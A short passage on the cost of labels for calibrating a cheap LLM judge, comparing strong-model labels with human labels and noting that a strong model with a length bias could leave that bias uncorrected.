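Xu, Zeng and colleagues estimate that 40 labels from a strong model would cost about 14 cents, ten times as much as the cheap judge's whole evaluation. Human labels would cost around $160 at Feng and colleagues' rate. Using the strong model's labels is risky here. If that model is also biased towards long answers, its labels will favour the uncorrected ranking and the rule will leave the bias in place.
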